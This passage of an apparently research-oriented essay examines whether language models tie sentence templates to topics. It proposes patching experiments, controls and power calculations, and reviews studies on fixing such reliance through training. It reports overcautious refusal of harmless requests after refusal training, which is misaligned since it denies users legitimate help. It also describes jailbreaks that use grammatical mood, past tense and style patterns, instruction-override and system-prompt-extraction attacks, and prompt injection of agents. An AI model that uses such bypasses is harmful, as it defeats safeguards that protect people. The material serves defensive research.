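| Copy the whole activation from the same question with synonyms | Towards "poetry" | Much smaller move | Towards "poetry" |

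The second and third tests are the most informative. Structure might move the answer a little and meaning might move it further, so the researcher should measure how far each moves it. One possible measure is the model's score for "poetry" minus its score for "Florence", before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that, for the ordinary questions, this difference is −4 when asking about Dante's birthplace and +4 when asking about his art. If copying structure B brings the difference to 0, the patch has moved the answer halfway.

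This would show that the structure is sufficient to change the answer, but not that it is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, the researcher would take a birthplace question in structure B that the model had wrongly answered with "poetry", and replace its structural part with one from structure A. If the model then answered "Florence", the mistake depended on structure. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests can disagree. If structure and a memorized phrase could each cause the mistake alone, replacing the structure would still leave the phrase to cause it, and structure would wrongly appear not to matter.

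The experiment also needs controls. Swapping along the direction between two unrelated templates should have little effect, and so should the original swap in the model before fine-tuning. The checklist for patching experiments in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also recommends repeating them with other random seeds, prompts and measures.

A second version could study refusals without harmful requests. A researcher could train a bookshop's chatbot to decline questions about how detective novels end, and train it on an unrelated exercise whose examples never include a refusal. They would then place the exercise's instruction before a question about an ending and patch the instruction's structure, meaning or exact wording. They could adapt Zhao and colleagues' scores to check whether the model still represented the question as being about an ending when it failed to decline.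 This would test all three explanations of the OLMo result.

### How patching could mislead

Acevedo and colleagues' results suggest that the structural direction would probably contain some meaning. Structure B puts the kind of fact first and the person later, so its average might capture what the sentence emphasizes as well as its grammar. Using several pairs of structures would help, because the same accidental difference in meaning is unlikely to occur in all of them. Sentences with the same tags can also differ in grammar. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot", where "with a spoon" describes the eating and "in the plot" describes the twist.

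A patch can also put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, and we combine the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre, even though both original points were natural. Replacing the part of an activation along u carries the same risk.

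Leaving the normal range is sometimes harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers. At other times it can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and that pathway may happen to produce the expected answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't affect ordinary answers, but an intervention could activate them.

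On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones did worse than chance in every model at identifying patches that had succeeded through a planted pathway. A better check limited later neurons to their range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patched model's preference for that answer disappeared. This worked fairly well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

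The same study gives a reason to find the structural direction by averaging rather than by searching for whichever direction produces the desired answer. When Liu and Chen used such a search on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways, for the kinds of pathway that pushed neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, they found almost no successful patches that depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful patches depended on such activity in one test of subject-verb agreement, which used a restricted search at the final token.

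Researchers who test only small models can also miss a mechanism that exists in larger ones. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) patched the last word of the first line of rhyming couplets in Qwen3 models to see whether the second line would rhyme with a different word. The effect was close to zero in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but it peaked at 0.48 with 4 billion and 0.74 with 32 billion. In the fine-tuning experiment by Shaib and colleagues, the 13B models already behaved differently from the 1B models on paraphrases, so the patching experiment should cover at least those sizes.

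Outside researchers can't run this experiment on GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't give them access to the model's activations. Unless OpenAI runs it, conclusions about that model will have to come from its answers to better-designed prompts.

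## Which tests would separate structure from wording?

Better prompts have to vary a sentence's structure while keeping its words and meaning the same. Neither of the two established ways of varying language in tests does quite this.

Prompt-sensitivity studies measure how much scores change when the same request is phrased in different ways. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested several kinds of paraphrase, including changes of vocabulary and of syntax, on 120 tasks and five models, for 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example. Work on this scale can show that a change of syntax affects scores, but showing that a model has linked a structure with a topic also requires checking which structures went with which topics in training.

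The other method uses minimal pairs, sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) explains that researchers check which sentence a model gives a higher probability. BLiMP, a widely used collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. A good score shows that a model has learned a rule, but the model may still not use that rule, as with BERT on the HANS tests.

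Minimal pairs can also test meaning, but comparing scores for meaning with scores for form is risky. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) found that models learned the form of one family of constructions much earlier in training than its meaning. The paper warns, however, that its tests of form and meaning involve different parts of the grammar. A test of syntactic-domain reliance should therefore vary both structure and meaning within one set of prompts and score every answer the same way.

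### Crossing template, words and task

Suppose a model's training data contains many geography exercises worded "Name the river in the poem". The prompts below cross two templates with two sets of words and two tasks. Each prompt would come after the same page of titled poems, only one of which mentions a river.

| Words | Task | Command template | Question template |
|---|---|---|---|
| From training | Identify the river | Name the river in the poem | Which river is in the poem? |
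| From training | Identify the poem | Name the poem about the river | Which poem is about the river? |
| New | Identify the river | Find the brook in the verse | Which brook is in the verse? |
| New | Identify the poem | Find the verse about the brook | Which verse is about the brook? |

A model that follows meaning should answer all eight prompts correctly. If the command template triggers geography answers, the model should tend to give the river even when a command asks for the poem, and new words should make little difference. A model that relies on vocabulary should respond to the training words in either structure. If the model has memorized one string, only its response to "Name the river in the poem" should differ from the rest, because the other seven prompts never appeared in training.

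The five settings in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* cover only part of a table like this. None of them keeps the original words but changes the structure, so a drop in accuracy on paraphrases could come from either the new structure or the new words.

The same design works for refusals. The researcher would place each sentence before a request that the model tends to refuse, such as a question to the bookshop's chatbot about how a novel ends, and count refusals instead of correct answers. The set should also include requests that the model ought to answer. Klerings and colleagues tested Gemma-2 2B on 100 benign requests that looked harmful. The model refused 25 when they were phrased as commands and 8 when they were phrased as conditional sentences. Because grammar affected that model's refusals even for benign requests, a researcher who tested only harmful ones could mistake a general change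 in caution for a failure to recognize harm.

### What the controls rule out

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random words of the same total length, in an order that matches no common template | Any added text has this effect |
| Many different fillings of one template | One particular sentence has this effect |
| The same words in another structure | The vocabulary has this effect |
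| A template equally common in training but spread across domains | Any familiar structure has this effect |

The most obvious omission from the published refusal test is a control with random words, which is needed because a disturbance can have an effect whatever its content. When Klerings and colleagues amplified an internal feature associated with commands, Gemma-2 2B refused every harmful request it had previously answered when the request was phrased in another grammatical form. Amplifying randomly chosen features made it refuse about 18% of those requests, so only the difference between the two rates is evidence about commands.

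Using many fillings takes more work, because each sentence has to fit the template and still sound natural. But it is feasible, since Acevedo and colleagues averaged over many sentences with the same template.

The template with no domain controls for familiarity. Suppose the linked template occurs 500 times in training, nearly always in exercises that got an answer. The template with no domain also occurs 500 times, but across many subjects and with refusals as common as in the rest of the data. If both templates lower refusals equally, the model is responding to familiar grammar in general.

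Nonsense prompts need extra care because they may differ from paraphrases in probability as well as structure. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that every model tested assigned lower probability to violations of meaning than to violations of syntax, although the probabilities overlapped a good deal. With an open model, a researcher can measure each prompt's probability and compare prompts with similar values.

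A model may also fall back on a default answer. In *Caliper* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B gave the same answer to nearly every nonsensical yes-or-no question. If that default is the expected answer, the model will appear to have recognized the template. A test avoids this problem if each possible answer is correct equally often.

Two further checks test the evaluation itself. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) tested minimal pairs made from one body of text on models trained on another, to see whether the pairs had quirks of their own. Similarly, a researcher could run the prompts on a model that never trained on the link between template and domain, where the effect should disappear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes using known positive controls and a null test that compares two samples from the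 same model. A suitable positive control here would be a model deliberately fine-tuned to follow the template. If the evaluation can't detect reliance on the template in that model, a null result for other models is little evidence that they don't rely on it.

### Labels from training counts

The published benchmark sorted templates by whether the model already answered correctly with them. This sorting can create a gap even if the model doesn't rely on grammar. Counts from training data avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's answers. With OLMo's public data, a researcher can tag every prompt in the instruction-tuning set and count how often each template occurs in each domain. They should also record how often the response to each template was a refusal.

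A template might then count as linked to a domain if it occurs at least 50 times, with at least 90% of those occurrences in that domain. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but fixing them before the test stops the researcher from choosing whichever ones give a result.

Shaib and colleagues took the two templates in their job-interview example and counted each in the dataset it came from. To find out whether either template identifies its source, they would also need to count it in the rest of the training set. If the reasoning template occurred 5,000 times elsewhere, its 54 occurrences in the reasoning data would be almost no evidence of which domain it belonged to.

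Klerings and colleagues classified the grammatical mood of the last sentence of each prompt in three open collections of post-training data. Commands made up 81% to 87% of the classified prompts in the Olmo-3 data, depending on the training stage, and 60% to 82% in the Tulu-3 data. These totals show a lack of variety, but not that commands predict refusal. If commands made up 87% of both refused and answered prompts, the form would carry no information about which response to give. Testing whether commands predict refusal requires comparing the refusal rate among commands with the rate among questions.

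Even perfect counts show only that a cue was available. Finding out whether it matters requires changing it, as in Eisenstein's example of restaurant reviews.

Instruction data also leaves out anything the model learned in pretraining. OLMo's pretraining text is public too, so researchers can at least count templates in a sample of it. Labels based on OLMo's data would be guesses for GPT-4o. An effect would still be interesting, but finding none could mean that OpenAI trained on different data.

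### Calculating an interaction

With the labels fixed, the researcher can test whether a template's effect depends on the domain, which statisticians call an interaction. Suppose the training data paired commands with geography and questions with literature. The accuracies below are invented.

| Task | Command template | Question template |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 90% | 70% |
| Literature | 60% | 80% |

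The interaction is the difference between the two rows' differences:

(90 − 70) − (60 − 80) = 40 percentage points

Each task scores 20 points higher when its template matches the one from training. Comparing only the templates' averages would not show this effect, because both are 75%.

Now suppose commands are simply easier to follow, and the literature row is 80% and 60%. The interaction is (90 − 70) − (80 − 60) = 0. An easy template raises the percentages in both rows, and an easy task raises them in both columns, so neither produces an interaction by itself. Sorting prompts by the model's earlier successes does not rule out these effects.

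The cancellation depends on the scale. A score of 98% has almost no room to rise, so a helpful template can appear to help only the harder task. Even in the second example, the interaction is zero in percentage points but about 0.37 in log-odds, another common scale for proportions. It is safer to choose tasks with middling accuracy and report both scales.

An interaction combines the errors of four measurements. With 200 independent prompts in each cell of the first table, its standard error is

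√[(0.09 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.16) / 200] ≈ 0.059

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 52 points. In general, an interaction needs about twice as many prompts per cell as a simple difference of the same size.

The researcher should calculate the interaction separately for training words and new words. If it were 40 points with the training words and 5 with the new ones, structure alone could account for only a small part of the effect.

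### How many requests are enough?

In the published refusal test, adding the synonym version of the reasoning text before the requests lowered refusals from 40% to 35.7%. To find out how many requests it would take to detect a fall of that size, we can use the standard formula for two independent samples, which *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, also implements:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

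The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.357, n is about 2,000 requests in each condition. With 1,000 in each, the power would be only about 51%.

Shaib and colleagues used the same 1,000 requests throughout, so they could have made a paired comparison, request by request. Its precision depends on how many requests changed outcome. Suppose 80 went from refusal to answer and 37 went the other way. Refusals then fall by a net 43, and dividing that by √(80 + 37) gives a test statistic of about 4.0, which is strong evidence. If the counts were instead 257 and 214, the net fall would still be 43, but the statistic would be about 2.0, barely past the 1.96 needed for significance. The published percentages fit both cases, so judging the result requires the outcome for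 each request.

If d is the share of requests that change outcome, the number needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For the example with 117 changes, d is 0.117 and n is about 490, a quarter of the number for independent samples. Pairing helps because models refuse some requests far more readily than others, and comparing each request with itself removes that variation.

Asking for several answers to each request also makes smaller differences detectable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example with 198 questions where asking for ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce it from 11 points to between 2 and 4 on a coding test with 164 questions. Both papers compare two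 models, but the same arithmetic applies to one model given two versions of a prompt.

Shaib and colleagues always took the most probable token, which isn't a good substitute for averaging because it can make a small shift in probability look like a complete reversal. Miller advises against changing a model's randomness just to reduce noise, and recommends using the next token's probabilities where they are available.

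None of these gains applies if the researcher counts related prompts, such as fifty rewordings of one request, as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* avoids this error by resampling whole questions with all their paraphrases. Miller found that allowing for related questions roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

A good test probably needs more fillings for each template before it needs more requests. When the four reasoning texts that shared a template were placed first, their refusal rates had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If other fillings vary as much, an average over four of them has a standard error of about 7 points, however many requests the researcher uses, while an average over 50 has a standard error of about 2. Ordinary fillings may vary less, because these four texts differed in meaning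 as well as wording.

A table with many conditions will also produce some apparent effects by chance. The researcher should name the main interaction in advance and correct the other comparisons for multiple testing, for example with Holm's method, which is included in *evalci*. With ten comparisons, this method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on.

### Tagging prompts and grading answers

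Part-of-speech taggers learn from ordinary text and use context to choose between possible tags, so they may be unreliable on nonsense. One disfluent sentence in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* begins "Paris operates bleakly frozen". Its template requires "frozen" to be a past participle, but the word can also be an adjective, and there is little context here to tell which it is. A researcher could choose words that nearly always belong to one class, run two taggers, and check any disagreements by hand.

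Grading can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under the usual automatic scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another language model judged whether the answers were right.

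The published benchmark searched for exact labels in the sentiment and inference tasks, so some of its gaps may have the same cause. But better grading doesn't remove every difference. When people checked the answers that Hua and colleagues had collected, 27% of the questions had right answers with some templates and wrong answers with others.

A model used as a judge might respond to the same template as the model under test, so it should see the plain request and the answer but not the added text. A nonsense prompt has no right answer to compare with, so the judge should record which task, if any, the model performed.

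Answers are particularly easy to misread as refusals. Klerings and colleagues checked 120 of their grader's decisions by hand and disagreed with ten. In nine of the ten, the grader had recorded a refusal where the human checker saw an answer. Those nine are 7.5% of the sample, which is more than the 4.3-point fall used in the power calculation. If the error rate is the same in every condition, much of the error cancels when the conditions are compared. But a reasoning exercise may produce answers in an unusual form, which could change the error rate, so the hand checks should cover each condition separately.

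A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give a harmful answer. When Klerings and colleagues suppressed the command feature in Gemma-2 2B, 23% of the refusals they tested became harmless answers and 8% became harmful ones. In one case, the model answered a request for a hateful blog post with a lament for the people the post was meant to target. A grader should therefore separate refusals, harmless answers, harmful answers and replies that make no sense. The accuracy of the harmful answers should be measured separately, because jailbreaks can reduce it (the jailbreak tax).

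The choice of measure also affects the size of the result. Klerings and colleagues mainly report how often at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, raising the success rate of each from 5% to 10% raises the chance that at least one of ten succeeds from 40% to 65%. In Gemma-2 2B, the most effective grammatical form raised success by 60 percentage points over ten attempts, but by 24 when the model gave only its single most probable answer. The ten-attempt measure is suited to studying persistent attackers, while the single-answer measure is better for estimating how much grammar changes a response.

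Reasoning models complicate these tests because they may paraphrase a prompt before answering, and the paraphrase can replace the template that the researcher chose. A model might then pass the test while still having the association, which could reappear when it answers without reasoning. Where a model allows it, the researcher should run the same prompts with reasoning on and off, and note whether the reasoning restates the task. The grader should see only the final answer, since a model may consider refusing in its reasoning and then help, or start on the exercise and then decline.

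## Does changing the training remove the reliance?

If a model relies on grammar because its training data paired each template with one domain, breaking that pairing should remove the reliance. Training a model on data without the pairing could therefore test both the explanation and the fix. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* calls for more syntactic variety in training data, "specifically within domains", but Shaib and colleagues didn't train a model on such data to see whether the reliance disappeared.

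### Variety and overlap

Varying the sentence structures within a domain might not break the link between structure and domain. In the invented training set, 400 of 10,000 prompts share a template, and 360 of those are about geography. A developer could reword the 400 prompts in ten different structures, each with 36 geography prompts and four others. The geography prompts would then be more varied, but 90% of the prompts in each structure would still be about geography. The model would have to learn ten associations, each from fewer examples, which might slow its learning, but each association would still improve its predictions.

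To make the original template uninformative, the developer would have to use it in 36% of the 9,000 prompts from other domains, or 3,240, which is the same rate as in geography. A prompt with the template would then be about geography 10% of the time, the same as any other prompt.

A direct test would be to fine-tune three copies of a model on equal amounts of data. The first copy would see one template per relation, as in the original experiment. The second would see ten templates per relation, with none shared between relations, and the third would see the same ten templates for every relation. If the correlation causes the fall in accuracy on cross-domain prompts, the third copy should show almost no fall. The second would show whether more templates help even when relations don't share them.

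The sentences would have to name the relation, though. With the neutral wording Shaib and colleagues used, nothing in a shared template would indicate whether the answer should be a country or a genre. The gap would then close because in-domain accuracy had dropped, which wouldn't solve the problem. The closest published tests changed other features of the training data.

### Altered sentences in inference training

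The oldest of these experiments concerns BERT's tendency on the HANS test to ignore which noun was the subject. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data had already improved BERT's scores, but the model might have learned only to pass HANS. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) instead made their extra pairs from sentences in MNLI, the ordinary training set.

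The study compared two explanations of BERT's failure. If BERT lacked the relevant grammatical knowledge, it would need many examples of each construction. If it had the knowledge but hadn't learned to use it for inference, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others too.

The researchers swapped the subject and object in some sentences and made others passive, then added 101, 405 or 1,215 of the resulting pairs to the training data. The best method used an original sentence as the premise and its swapped version as the hypothesis. With 1,215 such pairs, about 0.3% of the training set, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs where shared words wrongly suggest that the hypothesis follows. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

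Accuracy also rose on constructions that the swapping hadn't targeted, from 33% to 83% on relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on prepositional phrases. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels made no difference, so the benefit depended on the grammatical change. These results favour the second explanation, except for passives, where accuracy reached only 13% with the swapped pairs and 1% with added passive sentences.

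Min and colleagues showed that a few hundred examples that contradict a shortcut can change which cue a model uses, though BERT became less accurate on the pairs where its old rule had given the right answer. BERT's fault was using too little structure, so their results don't show whether more data would stop a model from giving templates too much weight.

### Refusals in matching styles

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the refusal hypothesis in *When Style Breaks Safety*. They studied style patterns, phrases such as "create a list of" that set the form of an answer. Two of the team, Suriyakumar and Ghassemi, also worked on *Learning the Wrong Lessons*.

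Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions in one style at a time, then tested it on 2,134 harmful requests. The model answered more of these requests after fine-tuning, regardless of the training style, but the increase was sharpest when the request used that style. Mixing in instructions without a style pattern reduced the increase, and training on varied styles produced the smallest increase overall. We would expect these results if the model had learned that requests in a certain style get answers.

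To break that association, the researchers added 50 refusals in the matching style to 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows the percentage-point change in attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer) after training. The test requests used the same style as the training instructions.

| Model and training style | No refusals added | Refusals in varied styles | Refusals in the matching style |
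|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, poems | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, legal documents | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, poems | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, legal documents | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

Refusals in varied styles helped, but only refusals in the matching style prevented any increase. This supports the argument about overlap, since the model needed training on refusals and answers in the same style. Matching mattered less when the training data already mixed styles. With two real instruction datasets, results for the two kinds of refusal differed by at most six points.

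However, a style pattern is different from a syntactic template. In a further experiment, Xiao and colleagues found that harmful requests for a list still had a raised success rate when their wording differed from the training instructions. The increase was much smaller for requests that shared only the opening word "create". The model had apparently learned more about the kind of output requested than about the wording. The researchers didn't vary part-of-speech sequences separately, so grammar may have contributed.

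They checked that the models still followed ordinary instructions well, but this is a poor measure of needless refusals, which are most likely when a harmless request looks harmful. The XSTest prompt collection is designed to detect excessive caution, but they used only its unsafe prompts.

The experiments on past-tense requests did measure this side effect. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 harmful requests in the past tense, each paired with a refusal, along with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They then made 20 attempts at each of 50 other harmful requests, and tested the model on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

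| Refusals as a share of the training data | Harmful requests that succeeded in the past tense | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training removed the weakness, but by then the model was refusing about a fifth of the harmless requests. It may also have learned to treat the past tense itself as a sign of harm. The researchers didn't test for this, which would have required asking it harmless questions about history.

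Li and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a good defence against prompt attacks. It should rarely reject harmless prompts, even ones unlike its training data, and should answer those about as accurately as familiar ones.

### Teaching a model who is speaking

Models trained to separate instructions from data have learned similar shortcuts. For one experiment in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the system message priority over the user's. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence, either to the user's message or to the system message, telling the model to ignore that restriction. The sentence should have carried more authority in the system message.

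Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training made the model less sensitive to which message the sentence was in, presumably because it learned to reject that kind of sentence anywhere.

The researchers then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples that contained no attacks. Each example had a task in the system message and a user message that could be read as either input for that task or a separate request. For example, if the task was to classify questions, the right response to "What if humans could live forever?" was "Hypothetical". They then tested the model as a password checker, using attacks collected from an online game. Some attacks were meant to extract the system message, and others to make the model grant access.

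| Training | Extraction attacks resisted | Access attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 4% | 4% |
| Initial examples | 33% | 33% |
| Initial examples, with retrained role markers | 35% | 32% |
| Initial examples, with a gap in position numbers | 62% | 37% |
| Initial examples plus swapped versions | 96% | 72% |

Swapping the contents of the system and user messages hardly changed the output of the model trained on the initial examples. It had learned to obey certain types of task, such as checking grammar, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data largely corrected this, as the last row shows.

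The improved model took another shortcut by treating whatever came first as the instruction. When the researchers put general sentences before the real task, accuracy on one test fell from 100% to below 50%. Changing only the numbers that mark each token's position had a similar effect. Training on examples with extra opening sentences reduced the problem, but Wang and colleagues argue that developers who work this way will keep finding new shortcuts to fix.

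They instead mark the source of the text more strongly in the model's input, by leaving a gap of 256 or 512 between the last position number in the system message and the first in the user's message. Software assigns these numbers, so an attacker who controls only the text can't imitate the gap, though they can imitate a system message's grammar. The model trained with the gap depended less on what came first, and its accuracy with ordinary passwords stayed within two points of the model trained without it. They also mention Wu and colleagues, who add a vector to every token to identify its role.

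Marking the input isn't clearly more effective than improving the training data. On the attacks in the table, the swapped examples helped much more than the position gap did. The experiments also covered only two roles, and the user's message was always data, which isn't true for a chatbot. They didn't vary grammar either, so we don't know whether a position gap would stop a model from attributing a sentence to the user because of how it is written.

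### Paraphrasing the text

Developers can also rewrite the prompt instead of changing the model. *Say It Differently* (2025) uses GPT-4.1 to rewrite each prompt in neutral language before the target model receives it, and reports a substantial fall in successful jailbreaks. It treats this as causal evidence that style was responsible. But rewriting changes vocabulary and grammar together, and it may also make a disguised request plainer or omit part of it, so the result can't show how much of the fall is due to syntax.

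Paraphrasing can also remove something the user needs, such as the errors in a sentence they want checked for grammar. And a faithful paraphrase wouldn't stop a prompt injection, because it would preserve the injected command.

Paraphrasing training data might remove a shortcut before the model learns it. Mateos Salles (2026) tested this with film reviews in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, an honours thesis at Brown University. Mateos Salles inserted a word or symbol into reviews with one label, so that it predicted the label, then had a language model paraphrase the reviews before training a small classifier on them. Adding the same word or symbol to new reviews led the classifier to the wrong label 50.1% of the time when the training reviews had not been paraphrased, and 18.8% of the time when they had.

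The remaining 18.8% may be mostly ordinary mistakes, since the same classifier got about 20% of reviews wrong when trained and tested on unaltered text. The 18.8% figure also hardly changed with the type of item inserted, even though the share of items that survived paraphrasing ranged from 3% to 21%.

Other results in the thesis are stronger evidence that paraphrasing is unreliable. Famous names often survived because the paraphrasing models treated them as meaningful. In one example with a colour word, "Aquamarine" became the title of the film under review. Grammar-correction programs left about 70% to 95% of inserted names and figures in place, since a stray name isn't necessarily a grammatical error. Mateos Salles then took cases in which at least three quarters of the inserted items had survived paraphrasing, and found that adding the item associated with the opposite label changed 62%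 to 85% of the classifier's predictions.

The thesis tested inserted items, not syntax. Paraphrasing should remove a template more easily than a name, because it changes sentence structure and tends to keep names. But language models also tend to reuse certain templates when they write. If a developer used one model to paraphrase all the geography questions and nothing else, a model trained on the results could learn to associate the paraphraser's templates with geography.

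One of the thesis's control tests shows that a classifier can come to depend on a paraphraser's style. DialoGPT-medium classified 79% of reviews correctly when trained and tested on the originals. After training on paraphrases, it still scored 79% on paraphrased reviews but only 59% on originals. The other two classifiers' scores changed by less than four points.

### Limiting what an agent can do

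Most of these repairs require the developer to know which cue the model is using, but restricting an agent's actions does not. In a case like Ye and colleagues' web-page experiment, ordinary software could keep the agent from sending a private file to any address the user hadn't approved. The software would check the address, not the wording of the command, so it would stop the transfer whether the model had responded to the command's grammar, its position or a false claim that the user wrote it. An agent that only summarizes web pages could also do without access to private files.

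These restrictions can't prevent a jailbreak when the answer itself is harmful, and they can't keep a false figure out of a report. They also have to let the agent do its job. An email assistant must be able to send email, so an injected request to write to an approved contact could still succeed. A developer could have a second language model review each message, but that model might rely on shortcuts too.
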